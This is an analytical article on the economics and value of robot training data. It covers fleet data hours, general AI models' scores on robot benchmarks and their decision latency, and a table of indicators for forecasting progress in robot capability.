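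Hours from working robots are easy to overvalue. SEER, a company whose controllers run more than 50,000 robots, has said publicly that it has gathered over 500,000 hours of robot data, TMTPost reports. That equals the estimate for the whole industry's high-quality data, so the two figures must measure different things. If most of those robots carry goods around, their data is of little use for training robots to use hands. A sorting robot's millionth ordinary parcel also adds little. The valuable data comes from the minutes when the robot fails and a person steps in, which become rarer as the robot improves.

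For forecasters, the main consequence is that spending on data could level off while capability keeps rising. The money would appear in company accounts as the cost of robots, maintenance and customer discounts.

### General AI models that control robots

The other possible break comes from models trained mainly for programming and reasoning. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, a sudden jump from the 27.6% that Huxiu reported for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Huxiu also reported a score of 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic showed Fable 5.2 using a real robot to handle a Rubik's cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw, but didn't give success rates.

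In an NVIDIA study published in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 and beat several specialised models, with the help of software that let it work as an agent. It took an average of 18.56 seconds per action, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup. At that rate, a hundred decisions would take 31 minutes, compared with about 12 seconds for GR00T 2 Turbo, the light version of NVIDIA's model. The ratio of 150 is only a rough guide, because one decision may cover more movement in one system than in the other.

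Two workarounds already exist. A general model can plan and check the work while a faster robot model moves the arms, as in NVIDIA's toy-assembly test, or it can write a program once that the robot then runs at full speed. Docca calls the second approach "agentic robotics", meaning the use of frontier agents to write readable code for physical robots.

Either arrangement would reduce the value of footage that mainly teaches the order of steps, but total spending on data would not necessarily fall as general models improve. Yao told 徐 that Mifeng's customers include developers of large AI models, who use recordings of people at work to train perception, decision-making and world models. Guosen Securities expects more of these developers to buy as growth slows in their digital businesses. On 13 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had moved its separate robotics researchers into its core model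 team. If general models improve partly because their developers buy human video, data still contributes to robot capability, but the effect is harder to see from outside. In its account of Fable 5.2, Huxiu doesn't say whether robot data or human video contributed to the model's jump.

### What a forecaster should track

Total hours and market revenue, the figures companies announce most often, are poor guides to capability. Hours of data can duplicate each other, and revenue can fall because data got cheaper. The quantities below are better guides.

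| Quantity | Recent value | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour prepared to order | 600–800 yuan | A fall below 300 yuan, which would make prepared video competitive with most teleoperation |
| Accepted hours from an eight-hour shift | 1 to 4, according to Yao | Customers' acceptance figures, rather than suppliers' |
| Gain in real-robot performance per doubling of data | 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1, in EgoScale | Whether it holds beyond 400,000 hours |
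| Robot demonstrations needed for 95% success on a new task | 5, for GR00T 2 | The same result on contact-heavy tasks and other companies' robots |
| Time a working robot runs between human interventions | rarely published | Steady growth at one site with the same tasks |
| Time per decision for a general model | 18.56 seconds | About seven halvings, which would match GR00T 2 Turbo |
| General models' success on real robots | demonstrations only | Success rates over hundreds of trials |

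Wang Xingxing thinks general-purpose robots will take off when one can enter any unfamiliar home and complete about 80% of everyday tasks on spoken instructions, 桐 reports. He thinks this could take two to three years in the best case and five to ten in a slow one. A forecaster could run a small version of this test every six months, with 20 chores in each of ten new homes, and record what each developer had spent on data by then. If the 200 trials were independent, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points, small enough to detect the kind of progress that would justify Zheshang's numbers.
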